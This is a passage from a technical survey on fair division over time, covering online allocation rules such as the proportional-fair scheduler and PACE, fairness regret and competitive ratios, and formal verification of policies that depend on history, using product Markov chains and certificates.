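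With three or more people, even full knowledge may not guarantee a TEF1 allocation. An example by He and colleagues with three people and 23 items has none. Elkind and colleagues proved that deciding whether a TEF1 allocation exists is NP-hard for desirable items. They conjectured that examples without one also exist for chores, but had not found any.

Fairness at every date can also leave everybody worse off. Suppose four items arrive that are each worth 2 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, followed by two that are each worth 3 to Ruth and 6 to Sam. TEF1 requires an equal split of both kinds, which gives Ruth a total of 7 and Sam 8. Giving Ruth the four early items and Sam the two late ones would raise their totals to 8 and 12 with no envy at the end, but Sam would have nothing until the fifth item arrived. Elkind and colleagues prove that this conflict with Pareto optimality (the requirement that no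 alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off) can occur with only two people. They also show that finding the TEF1 allocation with the highest Nash welfare, or the highest value of any other power mean, is computationally intractable even for two people.

Stronger guarantees fail in simpler cases. Envy-freeness up to any item, or EFX, requires that removing any one item from the other person's bundle eliminates envy. A person's maximin share is the most they could secure by dividing the items into $n$ bundles and receiving the worst one. Suppose two items worth 1 to everybody arrive, followed by one worth 2. To satisfy either standard after two items, Ruth and Sam must have one each. The third item then makes the totals 3 and 1. The person with 1 would still envy the other if the smaller item were removed from the other's bundle, and has only half of their maximin share, which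 is now 2. A decision-maker who judged fairness only at the end could have given the first two items to one person and the third to the other, for totals of 2 each.

*Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Choi, Li and Teh, 2026) shows that for desirable items, TEF1 guarantees everyone at least $1/n$ of their maximin share after every round, and that no larger fraction is always possible. The table summarises what can hold at every date for desirable items.

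| Guarantee | Cases where it is always possible | Cases where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 | Two people; identical values; at most two types of item; each value is either 0 or one fixed amount | Three or more people with different values |
| EFX | Two people, if each value is either 0 or one fixed amount | Identical values |
| Full maximin share | Each value is either 0 or one fixed amount | Identical values |

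Allowing items to wait helps in some of these cases. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (Choi and Li, 2026) shows that if the same set of items arrives every day, a scheduling buffer of at least $n/2$ rounds is enough for TEF1. Even with a buffer, EFX and the full maximin share can fail at some dates.

Without a buffer, TEF1 is easy to achieve over two identical days if people choose items in turn on the first day and in the reverse order on the second. *Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2024) left open whether TEF1 is always possible for three or more people over longer runs of identical days. Choi and Li have since settled the case of three days in which everybody receives exactly one item each day.

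Cookson and colleagues also show that, for two people, some allocation satisfies EF1 both on each day's items and on the totals up to every day. For larger groups of $n$ people, some allocation always satisfies EF1 within each day and a weaker guarantee at the end, under which one more item would bring each person up to $1/n$ of the value they place on all the items. However, EF1 within a day is a weak requirement when few items arrive. For example, if one item arrives per day, giving every item to Ruth satisfies it.

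A few rules guarantee TEF1 without information about future items. If there are at most two types of item, Choi and colleagues hand out one type in the order $1, 2, \dots, n$ and the other in the reverse order, repeating each cycle. At any time, each person is behind any other person on at most one type, and by at most one item, so removing that item ends the envy. With $k$ types, the same idea limits envy to $k/2$ items, rounded up.

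Another of their rules applies when everyone who wants an item values it equally, after dividing each person's values by a scale known in advance. The decision-maker gives each desirable item to the person who wants it and has the lowest rescaled total so far. The resulting allocation is EF1 and Pareto optimal after every arrival.

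## Online allocation rules that use running totals

Giving each item to whoever has the lowest total works well if everyone who wants the item values it equally, but it can be wasteful if their values differ. For example, when Ruth has 21 units and Sam has 20, the rule gives Sam an item worth 1 to him, even if Ruth would get 10 from it. A decision-maker who doesn't know what will arrive later needs a way to weigh the benefit available now against what each person has already received.

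### The proportional-fair scheduler

This problem arises hundreds of times a second in mobile networks. *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions* (Kushner and Whiting, 2002) describes a Qualcomm system in which a base station sends data to one phone at a time, in slots of 1.67 milliseconds. The rate at which each phone can receive data rises and falls with its signal. The station can predict these rates for the next slot but not for later ones.

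The proportional-fair scheduler, which Kushner and Whiting credit to David Tse, serves the phone with the highest ratio of current rate to average past service. This rule follows from trying to raise the sum of logarithms as fast as possible. Let $\bar u_i$ be phone $i$'s average after $t$ slots, and let $r_i$ be its possible rate in the next slot. If the station serves phone $j$, the averages change by

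$$\frac{r_j - \bar u_j}{t+1} \text{ for phone } j, \qquad \frac{-\bar u_i}{t+1} \text{ for every other phone.}$$

A small change in $\bar u_i$ changes $\log \bar u_i$ by that amount divided by $\bar u_i$. Adding up over $n$ phones, the sum of logarithms changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{t+1}\left(\frac{r_j}{\bar u_j} - n\right).$$

Only the ratio $r_j/\bar u_j$ depends on the choice, so the station should serve the phone with the highest ratio.

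Suppose Ruth and Sam are the only users, and each has already received 1 unit, which avoids dividing by zero. The table uses totals instead of averages, which doesn't affect the choice because both averages have the same denominator.

| Slot | Possible rates (Ruth, Sam) | Totals so far | Rate divided by total | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2) | (1, 1) | 6 and 2 | Ruth |
| 2 | (6, 2) | (7, 1) | 0.86 and 2 | Sam |
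| 3 | (3, 1) | (7, 3) | 0.43 and 0.33 | Ruth |
| 4 | (6, 1) | (10, 3) | 0.60 and 0.33 | Ruth |
| 5 | (3, 2) | (16, 3) | 0.19 and 0.67 | Sam |

The first two slots offer the same rates, but the station serves Ruth in the first and Sam in the second. Sam is far behind in slots 3 and 4, but the station waits for his signal to improve before serving him again. Over the five slots, Ruth receives 15 units and Sam receives 4. The product of these totals is 60, the highest possible for any assignment of the five slots.

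The allocation can turn out worse over short runs. If there are only two slots, with rates of (3, 2) and then (3, 0), the station serves Ruth both times and Sam gets nothing. With foresight, it would have served Sam first.

The scheduler needs only $n$ numbers to represent the whole history. In each slot, the station maximises a sum of the current rates weighted by the reciprocals of these numbers, then updates the weights. This takes far less memory than an exact planner's table of totals, but the scheduler does not plan for future slots.

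### Why it works in the long run

Kushner and Whiting prove that not looking ahead costs nothing in the long run if the rates are bounded, follow a stable statistical pattern and do not depend on whom the station served before. As $t$ grows, each slot changes the averages less, so random fluctuations cancel out and the averages follow a smooth path:

$$\frac{d\bar u_i}{d\tau} = h_i(\bar{\mathbf{u}}) - \bar u_i.$$

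Here $\tau$ is a rescaled time, and $h_i(\bar{\mathbf{u}})$ is what phone $i$ would receive per slot if the weights stayed fixed. If another phone's average rises, that phone's weight falls, so phone $i$ gets at least as many slots as before. Kushner and Whiting use this property to show that the path converges to the same averages from every starting point. No other scheduling policy can achieve long-run averages with a higher sum of logarithms.

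In one example, two phones have independently fading signals and mean rates of 572 and 128 bits per slot. If they took turns, they would average 286 and 64 bits per slot. Under the proportional-fair rule they average 429 and 96, or 50% more for both. Both gain because each phone tends to get its slots when its signal is strong relative to its own average.

*On the asymptotic optimality of the gradient scheduling algorithm* (Stolyar, 2005) proves long-run optimality for a general version of the rule that can serve several users at once and maximise other concave functions of the average rates. The weights are then the partial derivatives of the welfare function at the current averages. For alpha-fairness, the weight is $\bar u_i^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ gives more priority to users with lower averages.

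Real networks change, so the scheduler often uses a fading average, which moves a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards each new value. With 1,000 slots a second and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it covers roughly the last ten seconds. A phone that joins with an average of zero has a very large weight, so it gets slots even when its signal is very poor. Kushner and Whiting suggest starting its average near the value it is likely to reach.

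### The same rule as an auction

Gao, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2021), in *Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division*, reach almost the same rule from economics. Their method, PACE, gives each person a budget of artificial money per period. When an item arrives:

1. Each person bids the item's value to them times a personal multiplier.
2. The highest bidder receives the item and pays the bid.
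3. Each person's multiplier becomes their budget divided by their average utility so far, within fixed limits.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each have a budget of 0.5, and their average utilities are 0.8 and 0.5. Their multipliers are then 0.625 and 1. If an item is worth 1.2 to Ruth and 0.9 to Sam, they bid 0.75 and 0.9, so Sam wins. Sam also has the higher proportional-fair ratio, 1.8 compared with Ruth's 1.5. With equal budgets, PACE always picks the person with the highest ratio of value to average utility, unless a multiplier has reached one of its limits. The upper limit prevents someone who has received nothing from outbidding everyone else for an item they hardly want.

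Gao and colleagues prove that if items arrive independently from a fixed distribution, everyone's average utility under PACE approaches its value at the Nash optimum. The expected squared error shrinks at a rate of $(\log t)/t$. In the limit, nobody envies anyone else, and everyone gets at least $1/n$ of the value they place on all the items. PACE doesn't need to know the distribution, but the version they analyse scales each person's values so that an average item is worth 1.

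The market form also lets participants share the computation. In *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation*, Liao, Gao and Kroer (2022) study PACE when the pattern of arrivals changes. They point out that participants can update their own multipliers, so only the auction has to be run centrally.

### Choosing before the values are known

The scheduler and PACE both see the current values before they choose. Si Salem and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which the decision-maker picks an allocation $x_t$ and only then learns how much utility $\mathbf{u}_t(x_t)$ it gives everyone. An adversary may choose the utilities. The benchmark is the best fixed allocation in hindsight, and the fairness regret is the gap

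$$\max_x F\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbf{u}_t(x)\Big) - F\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbf{u}_t(x_t)\Big)$$

for the worst possible sequence of utilities. Here $F$ is an alpha-fairness function, such as the sum of logarithms.

Their online horizon-fair policy learns an allocation and a set of weights at the same time. For the sum of logarithms, it relies on the identity

$$\sum_i \log v_i = \min_{\mathbf{w} > 0} \sum_i \big(w_i v_i - \log w_i - 1\big),$$

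where the minimum is at $w_i = 1/v_i$. The identity replaces a concave function of the averages with a weighted sum, which the policy can handle one step at a time. After each step it makes two updates:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta_t \sum_i w_{t,i} \nabla u_{t,i}(x_t), \qquad w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} - \eta'_t\Big(u_{t,i}(x_t) - \frac{1}{w_{t,i}}\Big).$$

The first (primal) update moves the allocation in the direction that would have raised the weighted sum. The second (dual) update lowers the weight of anyone who received more than $1/w_{t,i}$ and raises it for anyone who received less. If a result falls outside the permitted range, the policy moves it to the nearest permitted value. The step sizes $\eta_t$ and $\eta'_t$ shrink over time.

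Suppose Ruth and Sam share a car equally and both have a weight of 1. A full day with the car turns out to be worth 4 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, so their half shares give them 2 and 0.5. With both step sizes at 0.1, Ruth's share for the next day rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because more time for her would have raised the weighted sum. Her weight falls to 0.9 and Sam's rises to 1.05. If she keeps receiving more, the weights will eventually shift the allocation back towards Sam.

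### When regret can vanish

When welfare is a weighted sum, standard algorithms make the regret vanish as the run gets longer, whatever the adversary does. Si Salem and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this when welfare is an alpha-fairness function with $\alpha > 0$ and there are at least two stakeholders. A version of their proof uses two sequences that differ only in the second half. In the first half, an allocation $x$ between $-1$ and 1 gives the two stakeholders $(1+x,\, 2-x)$. In the second half, they receive (1, 1) at every step in one sequence and (2, 0) at every step in the other, regardless of the allocation.

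The best fixed choice is $x = 0.5$ if the second half gives (1, 1) and $x = -0.5$ if it gives (2, 0). Either way, the averages are (1.25, 1.25). The decision-maker has to act in the first half without knowing which sequence will follow, and it cannot make up for a mistake later. The safest choice is $x = 0$, which leads to averages of (1, 1.5) or (1.5, 1). The geometric mean is then 2% below the benchmark, however long the run lasts, and any other average choice does worse on one of the two sequences.

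To rule out such cases, Si Salem and colleagues limit how far the utilities can stray from their average over the run, measured at the benchmark allocation. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The deviations, added up without regard to sign, grow more slowly than $T$. This allows occasional shocks, such as a surge in internet traffic after breaking news.
- The run divides into fairly short blocks within which the deviations almost cancel out. This allows regular patterns, such as different traffic by day and by night.

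The regret of their policy is then at most of order $1/\sqrt{T} + D_T/T$, where $D_T$ is the smaller of the two measures of deviation. They also show that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate. In their simulated caches, the policy reached the benchmark's average utilities even when file popularity kept changing. A version that aimed for fairness in each period could be both unfair and inefficient.

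Predictions can speed up the learning. Aslan and colleagues add them to a similar algorithm that shares out energy costs among servers and delays among phone users. *Optimistic Learning for Communication Networks* (2025), a survey of such methods, splits the regret into three parts, one each from learning the allocation, learning the weights, and the severity of the disturbances. According to the survey, the learner cannot control the third part.

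### Competitive ratios for Nash welfare

Computer scientists often measure online algorithms by their competitive ratio, the optimal welfare divided by the algorithm's welfare in the worst case. This optimum can use a different allocation at every step, so it is a stronger benchmark than the best fixed allocation. *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2020) studies divisible items that arrive one by one. The algorithm receives everyone's value for the current item but no information about later ones.

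Splitting every item equally gives each of $n$ people $1/n$ of the value they would get from having everything, so its ratio is at most $n$. Banerjee and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better than order $n$ without more information. Maximising the product of people's totals after each item is no better. Suppose Ruth has 1 unit, Sam has nothing, and the next item is worth 1 to Ruth and 0.001 to Sam. If Ruth gets a share $x$, the product is $0.001(1+x)(1-x)$, which is highest at $x = 0$, so Sam gets the whole item even though it is almost worthless to him.

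Their solution, Set-Aside Greedy, needs one prediction per person, the total value $V_i$ of all the items to person $i$. It divides half of each item equally and allocates the other half to maximise the product of the utilities, counting each person as already having the $V_i/(2n)$ that the equal shares will eventually provide. If Ruth and Sam each have a $V_i$ of 4, Sam counts as having 1 unit, so the rule no longer wastes the item on him.

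With accurate predictions, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of $n$. A person's counted utility starts at $V_i/(2n)$ and can rise by at most $V_i/2$, so it grows by a factor of at most $n+1$. Banerjee and colleagues bound the ratio by twice the average increase in the logarithms of these utilities, which is at most $2\ln(n+1)$. For 100 people this is about 9, compared with 100 for equal splitting. The ratio stays logarithmic even if the predictions understate everyone's total by a factor of $n$. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that even exact predictions cannot bring the ratio much below logarithmic.

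Egalitarian welfare is harder to protect. Banerjee and colleagues construct a case in which 100 people are split into ten groups of ten, and the members of each group compete for one item worth 0.5 to each of them. Later, nine members of each group each receive another such item without competition, while the ten people left out share a single such item. An algorithm that can't tell in advance who will be left out gives those ten people only 0.1 each. With foresight, it could have given everyone at least 0.5. The ratio of the best possible egalitarian welfare to the algorithm's grows at least like $\sqrt{n}$, even if the algorithm knows every $V_i$.

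In *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) observe that the worst cases for Nash welfare occur only when values differ by an exponential factor. They achieve a ratio of roughly $\log(\lambda n)$ without predictions if people's total values $V_i$ differ by a factor of at most $\lambda$. They achieve roughly $(\log \mu)^2$, regardless of the number of people, if people's utilities at the Nash optimum differ by a factor of at most $\mu$.

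A ratio of $\rho$ between geometric means equals a gap of $\log\rho$ between average logarithms, so ratios and regret can be compared when they use the same benchmark. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) covers both measures by subtracting the algorithm's welfare from a chosen multiple of the optimum. Water-filling gives each arrival to the eligible recipients with the lowest totals, and it has the best possible worst case under this combined measure.

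### A good score can hide an unfair allocation

Si Salem and colleagues object that a competitive ratio above 1 gives little information about fairness. The exact Nash optimum has useful properties, such as giving everyone at least $1/n$ of their highest possible return, but an allocation with nearly the same welfare may lack them. Suppose 100 people could each receive 1 unit. If 99 people receive 1 unit and the last receives 0.01, the ratio is about 1.05. If everyone receives 0.9, the ratio is 1.11. The first allocation has the better ratio but leaves one person with almost nothing.

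If an algorithm has a ratio of $\rho$, no other allocation can improve everyone's utility by a factor of more than $\rho$. This limits inefficiency, but the objection is right that the ratio alone does not guarantee fairness. Set-Aside Greedy has a separate fairness guarantee because its equal shares give everyone at least $V_i/(2n)$.

Si Salem and colleagues prefer regret because an algorithm whose regret vanishes matches the benchmark's welfare in the long run. However, it may distribute that welfare differently. In the earlier example, a full Saturday with the car is worth (4, 1) to Ruth and Sam, and a full Sunday (1, 4). The best fixed split gives them 2.5 each. A schedule that gives Ruth all of Saturday and about two thirds of Sunday leaves them with about (4.67, 1.34). This has the same product and therefore zero regret, but Sam gets little more than half of what the benchmark gives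 him. An algorithm with no regret can also be far from the best plan, which gives them 4 each and has negative regret.

An alternative is to measure fairness directly. For indivisible items, *Competitive Analysis for Online Fair Division under Multiple Fairness Notions* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compares the fairness guarantee an online algorithm achieves with the best guarantee possible in hindsight.

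### When choices change future options

All these rules assume that today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. A phone's signal doesn't depend on whether the station just served it. The mobile clinic from the earlier example violates this assumption because it loses a day whenever it moves between villages. If it starts in village A, the proportional-fair rule keeps it there forever, because the rule multiplies village B's weight, which grows without limit, by the immediate benefit of moving, which is zero.

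Looking further ahead solves only part of the problem. Suppose the clinic recalculates the weights every day and heads for the village with the larger weight, staying put if they are equal. It soon settles into a cycle of two days of service and one of travel, so each village averages 1/3, although averages close to 1/2 are possible. Cheung's algorithm avoids this by planning with the old weights until the gradient has changed by more than a threshold, so the clinic stays in each village long enough to make the trip worthwhile. Bai and colleagues' method updates its weights only between batches of complete runs, so it cannot correct an imbalance within a run.

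Delayed updates also need a long run to help. If the clinic starts in A and has only three days, it should serve A on the first day, travel on the second and serve B on the third. A planner that works backwards from the final totals finds this plan, while the proportional-fair rule leaves B with nothing.

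## Verifying a policy that depends on history

The proportional-fair rule leaves the second village without a clinic in every run, so a trial would reveal the problem. A policy with memory can also have failures that appear only after an unusual sequence of events, when its record reaches values that no trial produced. Formal verification tries to cover these cases with a proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components for verifying a policy. A world model is a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. A specification states which results are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the policy meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not, in a form that others can check. Engineers already use such methods for aircraft controllers and medical devices, and the paper proposes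 extending them to advanced AI.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this since 2024. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement less likely. The plan moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools for proofs. When it announced the change, ARIA (2025) explained that it was partly because AI was improving faster than the agency had expected.

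A proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a property proved for the model should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is about 90% for a run of 100 steps and 37% for a run of 1,000.

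### The controller and the product

To verify a policy with memory, one first writes it as a finite controller. Piribauer and Baier (2020), in *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes*, give the standard definition. The controller has a finite set of memory values $m$ and two rules:

- The action rule $\sigma(a \mid s, m)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ with memory $m$.
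- The update rule $m' = U(s, a, s', m)$ gives the new memory after action $a$ takes the process from $s$ to $s'$.

The verifier combines the controller with the world model into a product, whose states are the pairs $(s, m)$. The product moves from $(s,m)$ to $(s',m')$ with probability

$$\sum_{a\,:\,U(s,a,s',m)=m'} \sigma(a \mid s,m)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The controller has already made every choice, so the product is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states by chance alone.

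The verifier's next computation depends on the specification. For ex ante welfare, it needs only the expected returns, which it can find by solving one set of linear equations per stakeholder over the pairs $(s,m)$. It then applies $W$ to these returns. Ex post welfare and guarantees about individual runs depend on the actual totals, so the verifier must also attach the accumulated reward vector $\mathbf{c}$ and the step number to each pair, even if the policy does not use them. It then works backwards with the recursion for augmented states, omitting the maximum because the policy is fixed.

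Suppose Ruth and Sam's assistant shops for four weeks. Each week there is a 10% chance that cake has sold out and a 10% chance that tart has, but never both. The specification requires equal numbers of cakes and tarts at the end with a probability of at least 85%. The first of two possible controllers stores only last week's dessert and buys the other dessert if it can. The second stores how many more cakes than tarts it has bought and buys whichever dessert reduces the difference. When its rule favors neither dessert, each controller buys cake if it is available.

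| What the controller remembers | Equal totals | One person 4 units ahead | One person 8 units ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's dessert | 81.9% | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| Difference between cakes and tarts | 89.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% |

Only the second controller meets the specification. If a shortage forces the first controller to buy cake twice in a row, it then buys a tart and goes back to cake, so Ruth stays ahead. The first controller has only two memory values after the first week, but the verifier still has to track the difference to check it.

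If the shop's exact probabilities are unknown, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a world model specify a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check all of them. Suppose each dessert sells out with a probability of at most 10%, which can vary from week to week and depend on earlier purchases. Working backwards, the verifier uses the least favourable probability in that range at each step. For the second controller, this is always 10%, so the 89.1% guarantee holds for every such shop.

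### Checking a policy and finding the best one

Checking what a policy achieves can be easy even when finding a better one is very hard. Fan and colleagues prove this for Nash welfare in a setting without randomness. They turn the problem of dividing $m$ indivisible items among $n$ people into an MDP with one state per item. In state $j$, action $i$ gives item $j$ to person $i$, whose reward is the item's value to them. The process then moves to the next item.

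Every deterministic policy in this MDP corresponds to a division of the items with the same Nash welfare. Earlier work showed that, for some constant factor above 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within that factor of the best division unless P = NP. A polynomial-time planner that could do so for MDPs could also do so for divisions, so the same limit applies to planners. But a verifier can easily calculate a proposed policy's Nash welfare from the total value of each person's items.

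This result is stronger than the hardness of splitting presents into two equal parts, where a planner can round the values and still get close to the optimum. It doesn't contradict the near-optimal planner of Peng and colleagues, whose running time is manageable only for a small, fixed number of stakeholders. It also doesn't apply to ex ante welfare, because a planner can use lotteries to divide items in expectation. For ex post welfare, specifying a minimum level of welfare is usually more practical than requiring the best possible policy.

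In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) compare the two tasks when outcomes are random. They ask whether the total cost of a run satisfies given limits with at least a given probability. A guarantee that Ruth's total will reach 40 with 95% probability has the same form, with rewards in place of costs.

In the example, the first stage of a process costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The second stage offers a choice between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. The budget is 5. If the first stage cost 1, the certain option keeps the total within budget. If it cost 3, the certain option would exceed the budget, so the gamble is better. A policy that follows this rule stays within budget with probability 3/4. A policy that doesn't depend on the first cost does so with probability 1/2, whether it uses the certain option, the gamble or a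 random mix of the two.

The difficulty of the general problem depends on whether a policy is already given and on whether the process can return to earlier states:

| Task | No loops | Loops allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given policy | PP-complete | In PSPACE |
| Decide whether any policy meets the specification | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

PP contains the problems that a randomised polynomial-time program can answer correctly slightly more than half the time, and it includes all of NP. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP contains those that can be solved in exponential time. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. An EXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

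The first row assumes that the policy's product with the world model is small enough to write out before adding the costs. If the policy's own memory is a running total, that product may already be enormous. The EXP-completeness result allows specifications that combine several limits on the total cost. Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem is easier with a single limit when there are loops. Deciding whether some policy is certain to deliver at least a given benefit without exceeding a given cost, which involves two running totals, is also EXP-complete.

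As with the list of presents, the difficulty comes from large numbers. If the budget is small, an ordinary table works, because the verifier can treat all costs above the budget alike.

Simulation also makes it easier to check a given policy if an approximate answer is enough. With 10,000 independent simulated runs, the share that meet the specification is within 1.4 percentage points of the true probability with at least 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on how many totals are possible. But the simulation cannot rule out failures that are much rarer than one in 10,000, and it doesn't show whether a better policy exists.

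### Negative rewards and unlimited time

Some verification problems may have no algorithm. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2023) connects several of them to the Positivity problem, a question in number theory that had been open for decades when the paper appeared. The problem is to find a method that decides, for any linear recurrence sequence, whether it ever becomes negative. Each term in such a sequence is a fixed weighted sum of the preceding ones. For example, if the first two terms are 3 and 2, and each later term is the previous term minus half of the one before it, the next two terms are 0.5 and −0.5. Calculating terms one by one will eventually find a negative term if there is one, but otherwise it never ends.

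Piribauer and Baier build an MDP that encodes a given sequence. In the first part, a run accumulates a total $w$, which can be any positive whole number. The policy then chooses between two states, and the difference between their best values equals term $w$ of the sequence. Always choosing the first state is therefore optimal exactly when no term of the sequence is negative. That policy's value is easy to calculate, so a method for deciding whether any policy does better would solve the Positivity problem.

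The construction works for several objectives, including the expected value of $\min(R, 0)$, where $R$ is the total at the end of the run. This objective is concave in $R$ and measures the expected shortfall below zero, like the earlier objective for stakeholders who begin with an entitlement. The result requires rewards that can be positive or negative and runs with no fixed length. If several such totals must each meet a requirement with a given probability, the problem is known to be undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

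The same difficulty can arise even without negative rewards, when there are two totals that never fall and the final state determines which one counts. A fixed horizon helps because it makes the number of possible totals finite. For several of the objectives in the paper, algorithms can also approximate the best value, but deciding whether that value is strictly above a given threshold remains hard.

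### Totals that stop affecting the choice

Some problems with a single total that never falls are easier because the exact total eventually stops mattering. Piribauer and Baier call the level at which this happens a saturation point. Above it, an optimal policy can choose actions based on the environment state alone.

A courier is paid her accumulated earnings $w$ only if she reaches the depot. The direct road gets her there with probability 0.9. A detour adds 10 to her earnings but gets her there with probability only 0.5. Her expected pay is $0.9w$ on the direct road and $0.5(w+10)$ on the detour, so the direct road is better whenever $w$ exceeds 12.5. A verifier can therefore treat all whole-number earnings of 13 or more as one value. Piribauer and Baier prove that a similar threshold exists when the objective is the average result in the worst 5% of runs, or any other fixed share, if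 rewards are never negative. The resulting algorithms take exponential time in general because the threshold can be very large.

Most of the welfare functions in the earlier sections have no such threshold, so the policy needs to know who is behind however large the totals are. If Ruth has 100 units and Sam has 101, Nash and egalitarian welfare are both higher when the next unit goes to Ruth, and if the totals are swapped, they are higher when it goes to Sam. The same is true with totals of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001.

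If welfare counts each stakeholder's return only up to a target, that target is a threshold beyond which the verifier can stop tracking the return, provided rewards are never negative. With a target of 40 and whole-number rewards, the verifier needs only 41 values per person, however long the run lasts. This makes verification easier, but the welfare function treats returns of (40, 40) and (40, 400) as equally good. A decision-maker should choose this function only if the target captures what the stakeholders are owed, as a minimum number of medical appointments might.

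### Proofs that hold for every memory value

Some properties do not depend on the record. To check such a property, the verifier can ignore the memory and allow the controller, in each state, any action it would take there under at least one memory value. If the property holds for every sequence of allowed actions, it also holds for the actual policy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating unpredictable human behaviour in the same way, by checking every possibility in a set.

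Suppose the mobile clinic uses one unit of fuel to travel between villages A and B and can refuel only in A. The controller decides where to go by comparing the villages' totals, but it never leaves A with fewer than two units. To prove that the clinic can't get stranded, the verifier needs to check only two facts:

1. A clinic that leaves A with at least two units arrives in B with at least one.
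2. A clinic that leaves B with at least one unit has enough to reach A.

The proof covers every history of visits. It still holds if somebody later changes the welfare function or retrains the controller, as long as the fuel rule stays in place.

The method is sound, because it never approves an unsafe policy, but it is conservative and can reject a safe one. In Haase and Kiefer's budget example, the controller uses its memory of the first cost to choose between paying 3 and gambling. A verifier that ignores this memory must allow for the worst combination, gambling after a first cost of 1 and paying 3 after a first cost of 3. That combination stays within budget with probability 1/4, so the verifier can guarantee only 1/4 for a policy that achieves 3/4.

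Keeping a small part of the memory can solve this. Here, remembering whether the first stage cost more than 2 is enough. But a verifier that ignores the record can prove almost nothing about balanced totals. The assistant sometimes buys cake and sometimes tart, so without the record the verifier would have to allow for four cakes in a row, even if both desserts were always available.

### Certificates on augmented states

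Another program can also do most of the computation for the verifier. It produces a certificate, which assigns a number to each augmented state. The verifier then checks that the numbers for neighbouring states are consistent, without assuming that the program is correct.

To prove that a policy's expected welfare is at least $v$, the program supplies a function $L$ that satisfies three conditions. Without discounting, they are

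$$L_T(s,\mathbf{c}) \le W(\mathbf{c}), \qquad L_0(s_0,\mathbf{0}) \ge v,$$

$$L_t(s,\mathbf{c}) \le \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L_{t+1}\big(s',\, \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{r}(s,a)\big),$$

where $a$ is the action that the policy takes in $(s,\mathbf{c},t)$. The first condition makes $L$ a lower limit on welfare at the end of the run. The last condition carries the limit back one step at a time, so it also holds at the start.

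A second certificate can bound how much the policy could be improved. To prove that no policy has expected welfare above $u$, the program supplies a function $H$ that satisfies the same conditions with the inequalities reversed and $u$ in place of $v$. The last condition must hold for every available action, not just the one the policy takes. Together, the two certificates prove that the policy's expected welfare is within $u - v$ of the best possible.

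In the budget example, let welfare be 1 if the total cost stays within budget and 0 otherwise. We assign a value of 3/4 at the start, 1 after a first cost of 1, and 1/2 after a first cost of 3. The two options succeed with probabilities 1 and 1/2 after a first cost of 1, and with probabilities 0 and 1/2 after a first cost of 3. No option's expected welfare exceeds the assigned value, and the recommended option's always equals it. These three values therefore prove that the policy achieves 3/4 and that no policy does better.

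A complete table of values can be as large as the augmented state space, but a concave $W$ allows a much smaller certificate for the upper limit. Choose weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ such that $W(\mathbf{x}) \le \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$ for every return vector, as a tangent plane does. Let $V_t(s)$ be the best expected weighted sum still to come, from the ordinary Bellman equation. Then

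$$H_t(s,\mathbf{c}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c} + b + V_t(s)$$

satisfies all the conditions. Past totals cancel, as they do for any weighted sum, so the verifier needs only one check per state, action and step.

The drawback is that the limit may be higher than any policy can reach. In the earlier choice between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), equal weights give a limit of 5 on the expected geometric mean, but the best ex post value is 4. In Vamplew and Foale's two-step example, the limit is exact. The totals always add up to 8, so the smaller one can't exceed 4, and the policy with a record achieves 4 every time.

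According to Ammann, checking a certificate can be far easier than finding one, and neural networks can learn certificates that people could not realistically write by hand. A learned value function serves as a proof only once the inequalities have been shown to hold at every augmented state a run can reach, including states missing from the training data. Small violations are tolerable if the verifier can bound their size. For example, if the last condition on $L$ fails by at most 0.001 at any step, the guaranteed welfare over 100 steps falls by at most 0.1.

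As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects that what people still have to take on trust will mainly be the specifications and assumptions. For a fair policy, these include the welfare function and any guaranteed minimum. The programme therefore also funds research on how the people affected can deliberate about acceptable risks, and how to combine their preferences when information about them is incomplete.

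### Rewards after deployment

All these proofs assume that the controller's record is correct. An ordinary policy with a single reward doesn't need this assumption, because it can stop observing rewards after training. Vamplew and Foale point out that a policy on augmented states must keep observing rewards even after it stops learning.

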